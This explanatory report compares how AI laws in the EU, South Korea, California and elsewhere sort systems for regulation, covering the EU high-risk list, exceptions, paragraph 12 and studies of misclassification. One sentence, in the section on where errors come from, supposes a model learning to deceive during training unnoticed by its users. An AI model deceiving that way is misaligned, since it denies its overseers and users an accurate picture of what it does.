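# Risk-based and impact-based classification of AI systems, and what each misses

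## How AI laws sort systems and how sorting can go wrong

Most laws on artificial intelligence put heavy duties, such as testing, documentation and human oversight, on some AI systems and light duties or none on the rest. Each law therefore needs a test to decide which systems get the heavy duties. The European Union, South Korea and several US states have such laws, Canada drafted one but did not pass it, and Brazil has a bill. Some of the tests are based on what a system is for, others on how much harm it could do, how much computing power was used to develop it or how large the company behind it is.

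Legislators sort AI systems because their definitions of AI are wide. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Both a spam filter and a program that ranks job applicants fit that description. According to Gasiola's *Rebuilding the pyramid*, the European Commission, which drafted the Act, thought it disproportionate to burden every system that meets the definition regardless of its risk. Other fields of law make similar distinctions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group advising the state, gives the example of US banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

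Misclassifying AI systems causes problems for both regulators and firms. If a dangerous system ends up in a lightly regulated class, the regulator leaves its risk unaddressed and, as Gasiola points out, the firm may be fined once someone notices the error. If a harmless system ends up in a heavily regulated class, the firm pays to comply with rules that protect nobody.

### What the law sorts, and who carries the duties

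The EU's terms work well enough for the other laws too. Under Article 3 of the Act, as the European Commission publishes it, a *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its own work. A firm that sells a diagnostic tool is a provider, and the hospital that buys it is a deployer. The *intended purpose* is the use that the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Where a law sorts systems by intended purpose, the provider therefore writes part of the evidence used to classify its own system.

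The line between a *model* and a *system* is harder to draw. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent definition of either term. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system combines a model with other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. In 2023, for instance, GPT-3.5 was a model and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service built on it, was a system. According to the European Commission, an AI agent, which carries out tasks with some independence, will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, since it usually has some form of interface.

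A *general-purpose AI model* can do many different tasks and be built into many products. A *general-purpose AI system* is a product built on such a model, such as a chat assistant. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The EU calls the large-scale risk from capabilities at that level *systemic risk*.

### Risk against impact

In the AI Act, risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The Act does not specify how to combine them. The simplest way, which Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, set out before turning to its faults, is to multiply the two and add up the results over every harmful event:

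Expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of an event E and s(E) is its severity. *Impact* is the size of the harm, regardless of its probability.

In an invented example, severity is the number of people harmed. A water plant controller has a 0.001 probability of failing in a way that harms 10,000 people, and a tool that sets hospital waiting lists has a 0.5 probability of harming 20 people.

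- Water controller: 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 people.
- Waiting-list tool: 0.5 × 20 = 10 people.

The water controller and the hospital's waiting-list tool have equal expected harm, so a law that sorted systems by expected harm would have to treat them the same. Sorting by impact would rank the controller higher because it could harm 500 times as many people (10,000 against 20), while sorting by probability alone would rank the waiting-list tool higher because it is 500 times as likely to cause harm. A law that regulates any system able to harm 1,000 people would cover the controller and ignore the waiting-list tool, despite their equal expected harm.

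Expected harm can also miss systems whose failure would be severe but is unlikely. Suppose the controller's true probability of failure is 0.0001. Its expected harm drops to one person, which may put it below the threshold, although the worst case is still 10,000 people. Gasiola and colleagues object to expected risk partly because it can rate extreme but improbable harms as minimal risk. They read the AI Act as "severity-first", meaning that severity determines which systems deserve a closer look and probability is considered afterwards. A regulator who starts from probability will end up with a different set of systems.

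The probability of harm also depends on what one counts. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, the chance that any one conversation does harm is tiny. But if people hold ten million conversations with it in a year, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is above 99.99%. Both figures are correct, and a provider that may choose between them will prefer the per-conversation one. Worse, a provider may collect little data, observe no failures and put the probability at zero. Gasiola and colleagues call such practices "risk hacking". It is one form of *category avoidance*, in which a firm designs or describes its product so that it falls into a class with lighter rules, while keeping to the letter of the law.

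Severity is no easier to measure. Money can measure damage to property, but it is an odd unit for lost privacy or free expression. Courts and legislators can still rank harms from lesser to greater, but they often can't measure them more precisely than that. For most systems, then, nobody can do the multiplication above with real numbers, so legislators turn to things they can observe.

### Impact foreseen and impact done

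"Impact" can mean two things, and the names of the laws don't make clear which. *Anticipated impact* is harm that a system could do, judged before it happens, and *realised impact* is harm that has already happened. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many AI laws borrow, makes the same distinction. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards".

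In South Korean law and in Canada's failed bill, an AI system can count as "high-impact" without having harmed anyone. South Korea's definition, in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), covers systems that have "the potential to significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights" and are used in a listed area such as energy supply, medical devices or loan assessment.

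The EU's "high-risk" category and South Korea's "high-impact" category are more alike than their labels suggest. Both rely largely on a list of uses, drawn up with serious harm in mind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) renders the Korean definition of a high-impact system as one that may have a significant impact on life, safety or rights, "or pose a risk to" them. The European Commission wrote of an "impact-based approach" in 2019, before it settled on "risk-based".

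AI laws address harm that has already happened mostly by requiring that it be reported. The EU defines a "serious incident" by its results, which include a death, serious harm to health or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends incident reporting because regulators then don't have to predict every harm in advance. The report also warns that people often fail to file even mandatory reports, such as those on adverse reactions to vaccines. And when a reporting duty applies only after someone has been injured, it can't prevent that injury.

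### The tests in use

The laws and proposals use seven tests, often in combination. South Korea combines a list of uses with a judgment of impact. California combines training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with developer size. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding year, according to the California Department of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Size can also be measured by spending. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a trigger of $1 billion a year spent on advanced AI research and development.

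| Test | What it measures | Example | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | Probability times severity of harm | One reading of "risk" in the AI Act | Before release, as an estimate |
| Listed use | Whether the use is on a list | Hiring, lending, energy supply | Once the provider or deployer settles on a use |
| Anticipated impact | Size of the harm a system could do | "High-impact AI" in South Korea | Before release, as a judgment |
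| Realised impact | Harm already done | A "serious incident" in the EU | After the harm |
| Training compute | Floating-point operations (FLOP) in training | 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act | Before training, as an estimate |
| Number of users | People or businesses relying on a product | 45 million monthly users in the EU's law on online platforms | After release |
| Size of developer | Revenue, staff or spending | $500 million in revenue in California | At any time, from the accounts |

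### Missed cases and over-inclusion

Each of these tests is a *proxy*, something regulators can check in place of a harm they cannot yet see. As Ball and Ramakrishnan put it, "The law uses proxies all the time". But a proxy never matches the harm exactly, which leads to *missed cases*, where the law leaves a harmful system in a lightly regulated category, and *over-inclusion*, where it places a heavy duty on a system that would have done little harm.

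In a hypothetical country with 1,000 AI systems, 50 will do serious harm. The country's law lists certain uses, which cover 150 systems, including 35 of the 50 harmful ones.

| | Will do serious harm | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 35 | 115 | 150 |
| Not on the list | 15 | 835 | 850 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The list finds 70% of the harmful systems and misses 15. It also puts heavy duties on 115 harmless systems, so fewer than one in four of the systems under those duties are harmful.

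The legislature could lengthen the list. If the longer list caught 300 systems, 45 of them harmful, the law would miss 5 harmful systems instead of 15, but it would needlessly burden 255 harmless ones instead of 115.

Or it could drop the list and regulate whatever has more than a million users. Suppose this catches 60 systems, of which 30 are harmful. There are now 20 missed cases and 30 needless burdens, far fewer errors in total than under the original list, but they affect different systems. A tool that a few hundred officials use to decide on parole was on the old list and escapes the new test, while a popular photo filter comes under heavy duties for the first time. Compared with the original list, the user test misses 5 more harmful systems and spares 85 harmless ones, so the list is the better choice if one missed case is worse than 17 needless burdens. Legislators can't calculate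 how much worse a missed case is, and when they argue about the wording of a list, they are often really arguing about that.

In practice, regulators can never fill in this table completely. They discover that they missed a dangerous system only after it hurts someone. Systems regulated unnecessarily are even harder to identify, because the regulation may be why a system did no harm.

This is one reason to judge a test by more than its hit rate. In *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues suggest that policymakers check whether a definition tracks risk, resists circumvention, is clear and is flexible. There are trade-offs between these qualities. A compute threshold is clear but tracks risk only loosely, while a "significant impact" test addresses risk directly but leaves much room for legal dispute.

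### Where the errors come from

A law can missort AI systems by classifying the wrong thing, classifying at the wrong time, or relying on a poor proxy.

A law can sort models, systems, uses or firms, but harm doesn't always come from the one it picked. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train it, then lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the remedy applied to the system, while the data may have remained embedded in the model. By contrast, a Chinese court held the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, responsible for its obscene output, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the app had elicited that output.

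Ball and Ramakrishnan think that frontier AI rules should apply to firms. They argue that rules about models don't address a developer that poorly protects a dangerous algorithmic secret, or dozens of small models working together. Rules about uses fail because, if a model learns to deceive during training, the businesses that later use it are unlikely to notice. Such rules can also apply very broadly. On their reading of a 2025 Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would "decide" who saw the advertisement.

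The case for sorting by firm has a weakness, however. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions against generic measures of company size, since a small developer can build a very influential model (its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek) and a very large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Counting only a company's AI spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would exclude the large company but still miss the small developer.

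A law can sort AI systems at the wrong time. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and it learns how many people depend on the model only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that one can hardly expect a developer to follow rules on training data if it discovers after deployment that the rules apply to it. The facts closest to actual harm therefore become known last, when it is too late to carry out some of the most useful duties. A law that applies only once a developer finds a dangerous ability would also give developers a reason not to look, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out.

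**A poor proxy.** A law may classify the right thing at a sensible time but rely on a measure that no longer tracks the danger. Training compute is the standard example. It seemed a fair guide to a model's abilities until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the longer it computes before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 FLOP threshold then under discussion in California. The same threshold can also catch too many models, because ordinary models eventually cross it as computing gets cheaper. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that compute may work best as a simple first filter for identifying developers that deserve a closer look. That closer look can exempt harmless models above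 the threshold, but the filter still misses dangerous models below it.

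## The EU list of high-risk uses

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what they are for. Providers may sell systems that Article 6 classes as *high-risk*, but they must manage the systems' risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can be classed as high-risk either because it is a product, or part of a product, that EU safety law already covers, or because its use is listed in Annex III.

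### Products that already need a safety check

Annex I of the Act names EU laws on product safety, such as those on medical devices and lifts. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by one of these laws, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. The Act relies on an older decision that products of this kind are dangerous enough to need an outside check, and nobody estimates the risk of the AI system itself. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), the European Commission defends this approach as a way to keep low-risk products that contain AI out of the high-risk category.

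The term "safety component" was vague enough to cover software that has little to do with safety. In July 2026 the EU narrowed it in an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count. In a lift, a program that shortens waiting times would normally fall outside the definition, but one that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger would be covered. The manufacturer couldn't exempt the door program by calling it a convenience feature, because its failure would endanger passengers.

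Some dangerous products are regulated by the sector laws listed in Section B of Annex I, and most of the AI Act does not apply to them. Section B covered aircraft and road vehicles from the start, and the Omnibus moved machinery there too. An AI safety component in an industrial robot can therefore be high-risk under Article 6(1) even though almost none of the Act's duties apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

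### The eight areas of Annex III

Annex III covers systems that pose a risk because of how people use them. It has eight areas, each with its own specific uses.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification of people, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Road traffic, supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education | Admissions, grading, detecting cheating |
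| Employment | Recruitment, managing workers |
| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Lie detectors, judging the reliability of evidence |
| Migration and borders | Risk assessment of travellers, asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges, influencing elections |

A system isn't high-risk just because it is used in one of these areas. It must also have one of the uses listed for that area, and the list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The list covers pricing software for life insurance but not for car insurance. It also covers programs that score a person's credit, but not those that score only companies, even if they also check an owner who backs the company's loan. When an accounting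 firm uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering, it acts for itself and not for the police, so its system falls outside the law enforcement area. None of these distinctions depends on how much harm the particular system does.

Whether a system is on the list depends on its intended purpose, and the provider must determine the system's class before selling it. A system can therefore be high-risk before anyone has used it.

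Adding a human to the process does not change a system's risk class. The European Commission reasons that a person who checks the output doesn't change what the system is for. High-risk systems are also required to have human oversight, so it would be odd if having it exempted them from the high-risk duties. The person's role matters only as evidence that the system's task is small enough to qualify for an exception.

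### Four exceptions, and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system with a listed use out of the high-risk class. One of four conditions is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts school applications by grade level qualifies, but software that ranks the applicants does not.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in a written decision. Proposing a substantially different decision goes too far.
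- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistent grading by a teacher, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work, such as finding the legal provisions that officials need for decisions on benefits. A recommendation on a particular claim is no longer preparation.

Article 6(3) begins with the general principle that a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. Under the European Commission's draft, a system qualifies for this exemption only if it meets one of the four conditions, with no separate assessment of risk. A firm with excellent evidence that its ranking tool harms nobody can't use that evidence to leave the high-risk class. A system that meets one of the conditions may leave it "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". At this stage too, the EU judges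 a system by its type of task rather than its risk.

A system that profiles people can't use any of the four exceptions. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, since it involves no judgment or prediction. Customs software that rates the risk of a consignment doesn't profile people, because it evaluates goods. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool compares recruiters' decisions with earlier ones, which could fit the exception for detecting patterns, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Many uses in Annex III consist of judging individual people, and for those uses the exceptions cover little more than clerical software.

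A provider also can't rely on an exception for one module if that module is part of a larger system that shapes decisions about people. The Commission would assess the larger system as a whole, and it would also treat a group of AI agents that work together as one system.

### Who decides, and who can change the list

The provider decides whether an exception applies, without needing an authority's approval first. The law firm Freshfields describes this as a self-declaration. The provider must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to a national authority on request.

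In the Omnibus, the European Union kept this registration but removed two items from the information providers must enter. It wanted to cut costs while still letting authorities and the public see which systems providers have exempted. An entry in the database shows that a provider has claimed an exemption, but an authority has to request the assessment behind the claim to judge whether it is sound.

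The European Commission can add, change or remove uses in Annex III by *delegated act*, a rule that the Commission writes itself. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission must review the list every year. It can also add or change exceptions if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that the list includes harmless systems, and it must delete an exception if similar evidence shows that people need the protection. No change to the exceptions may lower the overall level of protection.

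### Duties from December 2027

No provider has to comply with any of this yet. The duties on listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026 and those on products a year later. In the Omnibus, the European Union moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

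For some systems the delay will last much longer than 16 months. The duties apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling identical units after that date. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, as long as nobody redesigns it. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

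### General-purpose systems and paragraph 12

A list of uses works best for a product with one use. A chat assistant can rank job applicants, mark exams and suggest recipes, and its provider may not know which of these a customer plans to do. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) starts from the view that the user sets the purpose of such a system. On that view, a user who chose a high-risk use could take on the provider's duties.

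Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines would give providers more responsibility for ruling out high-risk uses. If a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose would include those uses and the system would be high-risk, especially where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising or examples promote them. The provider would have to state the limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

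DLA Piper objects that this amounts to a presumption against broadly marketed systems and "may set a high bar" for escaping it. Many providers advertise their assistants for human resources, legal research and public administration, which all overlap with uses listed in Annex III. These providers would have to drop some of that marketing or accept the duties for high-risk systems.

Paragraph 12 also fits awkwardly with the text of the Act. The intended purpose is supposed to be what the provider states, but paragraph 12 bases it on what the provider failed to exclude. The Act separates intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, yet paragraph 12 makes foreseeability part of the test for what the provider intended. Article 25 has a rule for general-purpose systems that become high-risk only when someone changes their purpose. That rule would rarely apply if nearly every chat assistant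 were high-risk from the start.

Paragraph 12 is easier to defend as policy than as a reading of the Act. A company that advertises an assistant for every task at work has, in ordinary language, advertised it for hiring. Without a rule like this, the company could earn money from recruiters and leave the legal duties to them.

Lawyers also disagree about what determines whether a system is high-risk under the draft. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, points to the system's intended purpose. DLA Piper, writing about recruitment software, points to its effect on individuals, whatever the stated purpose. The draft supports both readings, because a system's purpose puts it on the list and its influence on decisions determines whether an exception removes it. But a provider can't always foresee that influence. DLA Piper notes that a tool sold only as support may determine the outcome in practice,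 particularly if it filters candidates early. The firm also expects some in the financial sector to complain that the credit category, which includes mortgages and general consumer loans, is too broad.

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its legal deadline, and consulted on it over the summer. According to the German firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, there is no formal timetable for adoption. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the Commission could still rewrite paragraph 12. Even the final guidelines will not bind anyone, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

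### One chat assistant under three descriptions

An employer who asks a chat assistant to rank 200 job applicants by their CVs is putting it to a high-risk use, even if a manager makes the final choice. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of such a use. None of the four exceptions can apply, because ranking evaluates how well each person is likely to do the job, which is profiling. Who has the provider's duties depends on how the seller described the assistant.

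| Seller's description | Class when sold | Provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| "Finds your best applicants" | High-risk | The seller |
| "Helps with any task at work", with one line in the terms of service that excludes recruitment | High-risk, under paragraph 12 | The seller |
| "Drafts and summarises documents", with all materials excluding recruitment and the other listed uses | Not high-risk | The employer, once it ranks applicants |

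If the seller offers the assistant for recruitment, the employer is only a deployer. Under Article 25, the employer would become a provider if it put its own name on the assistant or substantially modified it.

If the seller offers the assistant for any task, the answer depends on paragraph 12. If the Commission drops that paragraph or a court rejects it, the assistant would probably not be high-risk when sold. An employer that used it to rank applicants would then change its purpose, and Article 25 would make the employer the provider. The provider's duties would pass from the software company to an employer such as a chain of bakeries, even though the software, the advertising and the applicants were the same.

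With the narrow description, the employer becomes the provider whether or not paragraph 12 survives. It must then document and assess a system it did not build. Normally the original seller has to help. In the Omnibus, the European Union specified what this help includes, such as technical documentation, known failures and access for testing, and allowed fines for sellers that refuse. But a seller doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, as this seller has. A careful employer would see the problem and not use the assistant to rank applicants. If a careless employer does so, the applicants depend on a provider that knows little about the system and has no right to find out more.

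The employer could keep the assistant out of the high-risk class by limiting it to narrower tasks. DLA Piper lists arranging CV data, detecting duplicates and planning interviews among the tasks that may fall outside the class, as long as they do not affect the substance of a decision.

### Whether a fixed list is risk-based

The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that the AI Act is not truly risk-based, because it fixes its categories in advance instead of assessing the risk of each system. He considers the high-risk category both too broad and too narrow. Software that detects duplicates or polishes language can fall under Annex III merely because of the sector it is used in, and its provider must then show that it qualifies for an exception. A healthcare tool that does not qualify as a medical device may affect patients in many ways and still escape the high-risk duties. The Act also requires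 a risk management system only for systems already classed as high-risk, so other providers do not have to look for risks, and providers of high-risk systems work to reduce risks that the legislature has presumed.

Ebers also questions where the list came from. Article 7 contains criteria for amending Annex III, but neither the Act nor the documents published with it explain how such criteria were used to choose the original eight areas. The European Commission relied heavily on public consultations and conceded that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Parliament and the Council then added further uses with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and largely arbitrary.

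A third complaint is that the Act does not weigh benefits against risks. EU law on medical devices allows a manufacturer to justify a device's risks by its benefits. Some opaque AI systems are more accurate than transparent ones, and Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act would let that accuracy count in their favour. The Commission must consider benefits only when it amends Annex III, and then as one factor among many.

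The argument for a list is that it gives firms legal certainty, and the European Commission makes part of this case in its draft guidelines. Because the list is exhaustive, most systems in the eight areas avoid the heavy duties, and because the Act applies directly, a system has the same class in every member state. If each provider had to estimate its system's risk, authorities in 27 countries could reach different answers about the same product. Because providers must classify systems before release, they would also have little or no data on harm, and the difficulties with expected harm that Gasiola and colleagues describe would affect every classification.

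One of Ebers's arguments strengthens this reply. He doubts that violations of fundamental rights can be ranked from trivial to serious, since an act either violates a right or does not. Annex III lists many uses in order to protect rights, such as equal treatment in hiring. If nobody can measure those harms in degrees, assessing risk case by case would not rank them reliably either. Ebers would prefer to protect rights by other legal means, but that would be a different law from the one the EU passed.

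Ebers's complaint about evidence is harder to answer, because a list can be clear but badly chosen. He wants the Commission to use its existing powers and to base changes to Annex III on data and a published method. He also objects that makers of AI-enabled machines had to follow two overlapping sets of rules, but this objection is weaker now that the Omnibus has moved machinery to Section B.

The list also provides less certainty than its defenders suggest. The Commission's draft guidance on Annex III alone runs to nearly 150 pages. A firm that sells software only for ranking job applicants can tell from the list whether its product is covered, but a firm that sells a general assistant has to work out whether its advertising, examples and contracts together exclude every listed use. It can't be sure that this is the right test until the Commission adopts or drops paragraph 12.

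## Misclassification and avoidance under the EU list

Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are on the EU list, so the list protects people only if providers read it correctly. Researchers have tested this with company staff and with a language model. They had no court rulings to check the answers against, so their studies show where classification is confusing more reliably than how often it is wrong.

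### 106 company systems under the draft law

The oldest of these studies, appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), is out of date because it was published while the EU was still negotiating the Act. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, took 106 systems from a public library of business uses, covering ten company functions such as purchasing and human resources. It asked whether the draft law applied to each system, whether the system would be prohibited and, if not, whether it would be high-risk.

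The study classified 19 of its 106 systems (18%) as high-risk and 44 (42%) as low-risk. One might have been prohibited, and the remaining 42 (40%) were unclear. The European Commission had expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. If all the unclear systems were high-risk, the share in this sample would be 58%.

Systems in some departments were easy to classify. Nine of the ten in human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven out of ten were unclear. One hard case was a set of bridge cameras that look for damage on passing trains. The cameras are part of neither the train nor the railway, but if they miss damage, people could get hurt. Another was software that suggests routes to truck drivers. The draft covered systems that allocate tasks to workers, and appliedAI thought a suggestion might become a "task" if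 the employer punished drivers for ignoring it.

These percentages are weak evidence about the Act as passed, because the wording changed and the Commission's draft guidelines have since settled some of the questions, such as whether a company's money-laundering checks count as law enforcement. appliedAI also warned that its sample was not representative and that some cases were unclear only because the library described them too briefly. After talking to the EU institutions, it expected that most of the unclear cases could end up as low-risk. There is also reason for some caution about the 40%, because appliedAI's partner companies, which would have to pay for compliance, helped design the method. Still, the phrases it identified were ambiguous, and some confused people again two years later.

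### 78 employees and a web tool

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the categories in the Act's final text into a web tool that classifies an AI system from the user's answers to a series of questions. All three work at the engineering company Siemens, and their participants were employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven participants each classified one of their own AI projects while researchers watched. Another 67 used the tool alone while it logged their clicks, and then filled in a questionnaire.

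Of those 67, 21 had trouble with particular questions. Nine named the question of whether EU product law covers the system and requires an outside check. Answering it may require knowing the scope and procedures of some 20 laws. The term "safety component" also caused trouble because the EU's machinery law defines it differently, so an engineer who knows that law can apply the wrong definition without noticing. (The Omnibus later rewrote the AI Act's definition.) Several people went wrong on the prohibited practices because they thought about how somebody might misuse the system instead of what it was for, which can make a harmless system look illegal.

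Systems with many functions and systems still in development were the hardest to classify, as one would expect from a test based on intended purpose. Providers of chat assistants are likely to have the same difficulty because their systems have many functions.

Schnitzer and colleagues measured participants' confidence but did not compare their answers with a correct classification, so the study has no error rate. Half of the observed participants who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool by themselves. But confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy, since someone with the wrong definition of "safety component" may still feel sure. The 67 participants rated access to an expert as the most helpful support on offer, yet only six clicked to get it. Most preferred definitions and worked examples, which the Commission's draft guidelines now supply in large numbers.

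### What precision and recall mean for the high-risk class

Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) do report error rates in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, but for a language model. They wrote the Act's rules as flowcharts and used these to prompt one model, gpt-oss-120b, to describe 339 invented AI systems, each intended to fit a preselected class. A second model, Mistral Small 3.2, then classified each system from its description and relevant articles of the Act. In this benchmark, the "limited" class consists mostly of systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine.

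*Recall* is the share of systems in a class that the model correctly put in that class. *Precision* is the share of systems the model put in a class that belonged there. The last two columns convert these rates into approximate numbers of systems.

| Class | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | In the class but not found | Wrongly put in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 8 | 10 |
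| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 10 | 17 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 10 | 71 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 70 | 1 |

The model classified 76 of the 86 high-risk systems correctly and the other 10 incorrectly. It also classified 17 systems from other classes as high-risk. These errors correspond only roughly to missed cases and over-inclusion, because the model may have classified some of the 10 as prohibited, a heavier class, and some of the 17 may really have been prohibited. Davvetas and colleagues don't break the errors down that far.

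Precision would probably be lower in practice, because a quarter of the invented systems were high-risk, well above the Commission's estimate for real ones. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 real systems are high-risk and the model makes errors at the same rates as in the test. It would find 88 of the 100 but would also wrongly flag about 60 of the other 900. Only 59% of the flagged systems would then be high-risk, compared with 82% in the test.

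The model did worst on minimal-risk systems, putting about 70 of the 99 into higher-risk classes. Davvetas and colleagues attribute this to the Act, which specifies what is prohibited or high-risk but does not clearly define the two lower classes. A cautious firm that relied on such a tool would take on duties the Act doesn't impose on it.

### Why a correct label does not prove danger

An answer counts as correct in this test if it matches the class the researchers asked for when they had the scenario written. They checked the scenarios as far as they could, but acknowledge that legal experts still need to validate them. Some of the labels are doubtful. Davvetas and colleagues concede that one scenario, a system that manipulates social media content to influence voting, could be either high-risk or prohibited. They also use the Act's rules on training data, in Article 10, as one mark of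 limited risk, although those rules apply to high-risk systems. Each scenario has only one label, but a real system can be high-risk and also have transparency duties, a combination that Schnitzer and colleagues allowed for in their tool.

Even if lawyers had checked every label, the test would measure only whether the model can apply the list, and the list is itself a proxy for harm. In the earlier example of an invented country with 1,000 AI systems, the list covered 35 of the 50 harmful ones. A classifier with a recall of 0.88 would find about 31 of those 35. That would leave 19 harmful systems under light rules, 4 because the classifier misclassified them and 15 because the legislature never listed them. A perfect classifier would catch the 4 and score 100% on the test, but it would still miss the 15.

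### When an updated system becomes a new one

Even a correct classification can go out of date, because providers keep changing their software. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model on new data every night for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new way of explaining the results, while the hospital's engineers make changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same. Many doctors disagree and want a full reassessment.

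The Act deals with this through *substantial modification*, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. After such a change, the system legally counts as new and needs a new assessment. If the hospital's provider had described the nightly retraining in advance, the retrained system would legally be the same system. If it hadn't, whether the system counted as new would depend on whether the retraining affected compliance. If the hospital's engineers made the substantial change, the hospital could take on the provider's duties.

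A provider therefore has a reason to list as many future changes as it can in the first assessment. Ferrario doubts that anyone could foresee them all, particularly for generative AI, and expects vague rules to tempt firms to avoid reassessment.

The definition has another gap, which matters more for classification. It compares a change with the original assessment of a high-risk system, but a system outside the high-risk class never had one. If a tool that summarises CVs starts to score them after an update, there is no earlier assessment to compare it with, and the provider has to notice for itself that the tool is now on the list. How long a product sold before December 2027 may stay outside the rules also depends on how much the system has changed.

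Ferrario also asks when two systems on sale at the same time count as one. Suppose two airports buy facial recognition systems from the same vendor. The systems use the same models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs more. The airports' purchasing officials might call them the same system, while the vendor would call them different. For systems on the Annex III list, the Act has no test to settle this. The gap could matter a good deal if, for example, a hiring tool turns out to discriminate and resellers offer versions of it under five other names. An authority would then have to work out whether its order to correct the tool covers those versions too.

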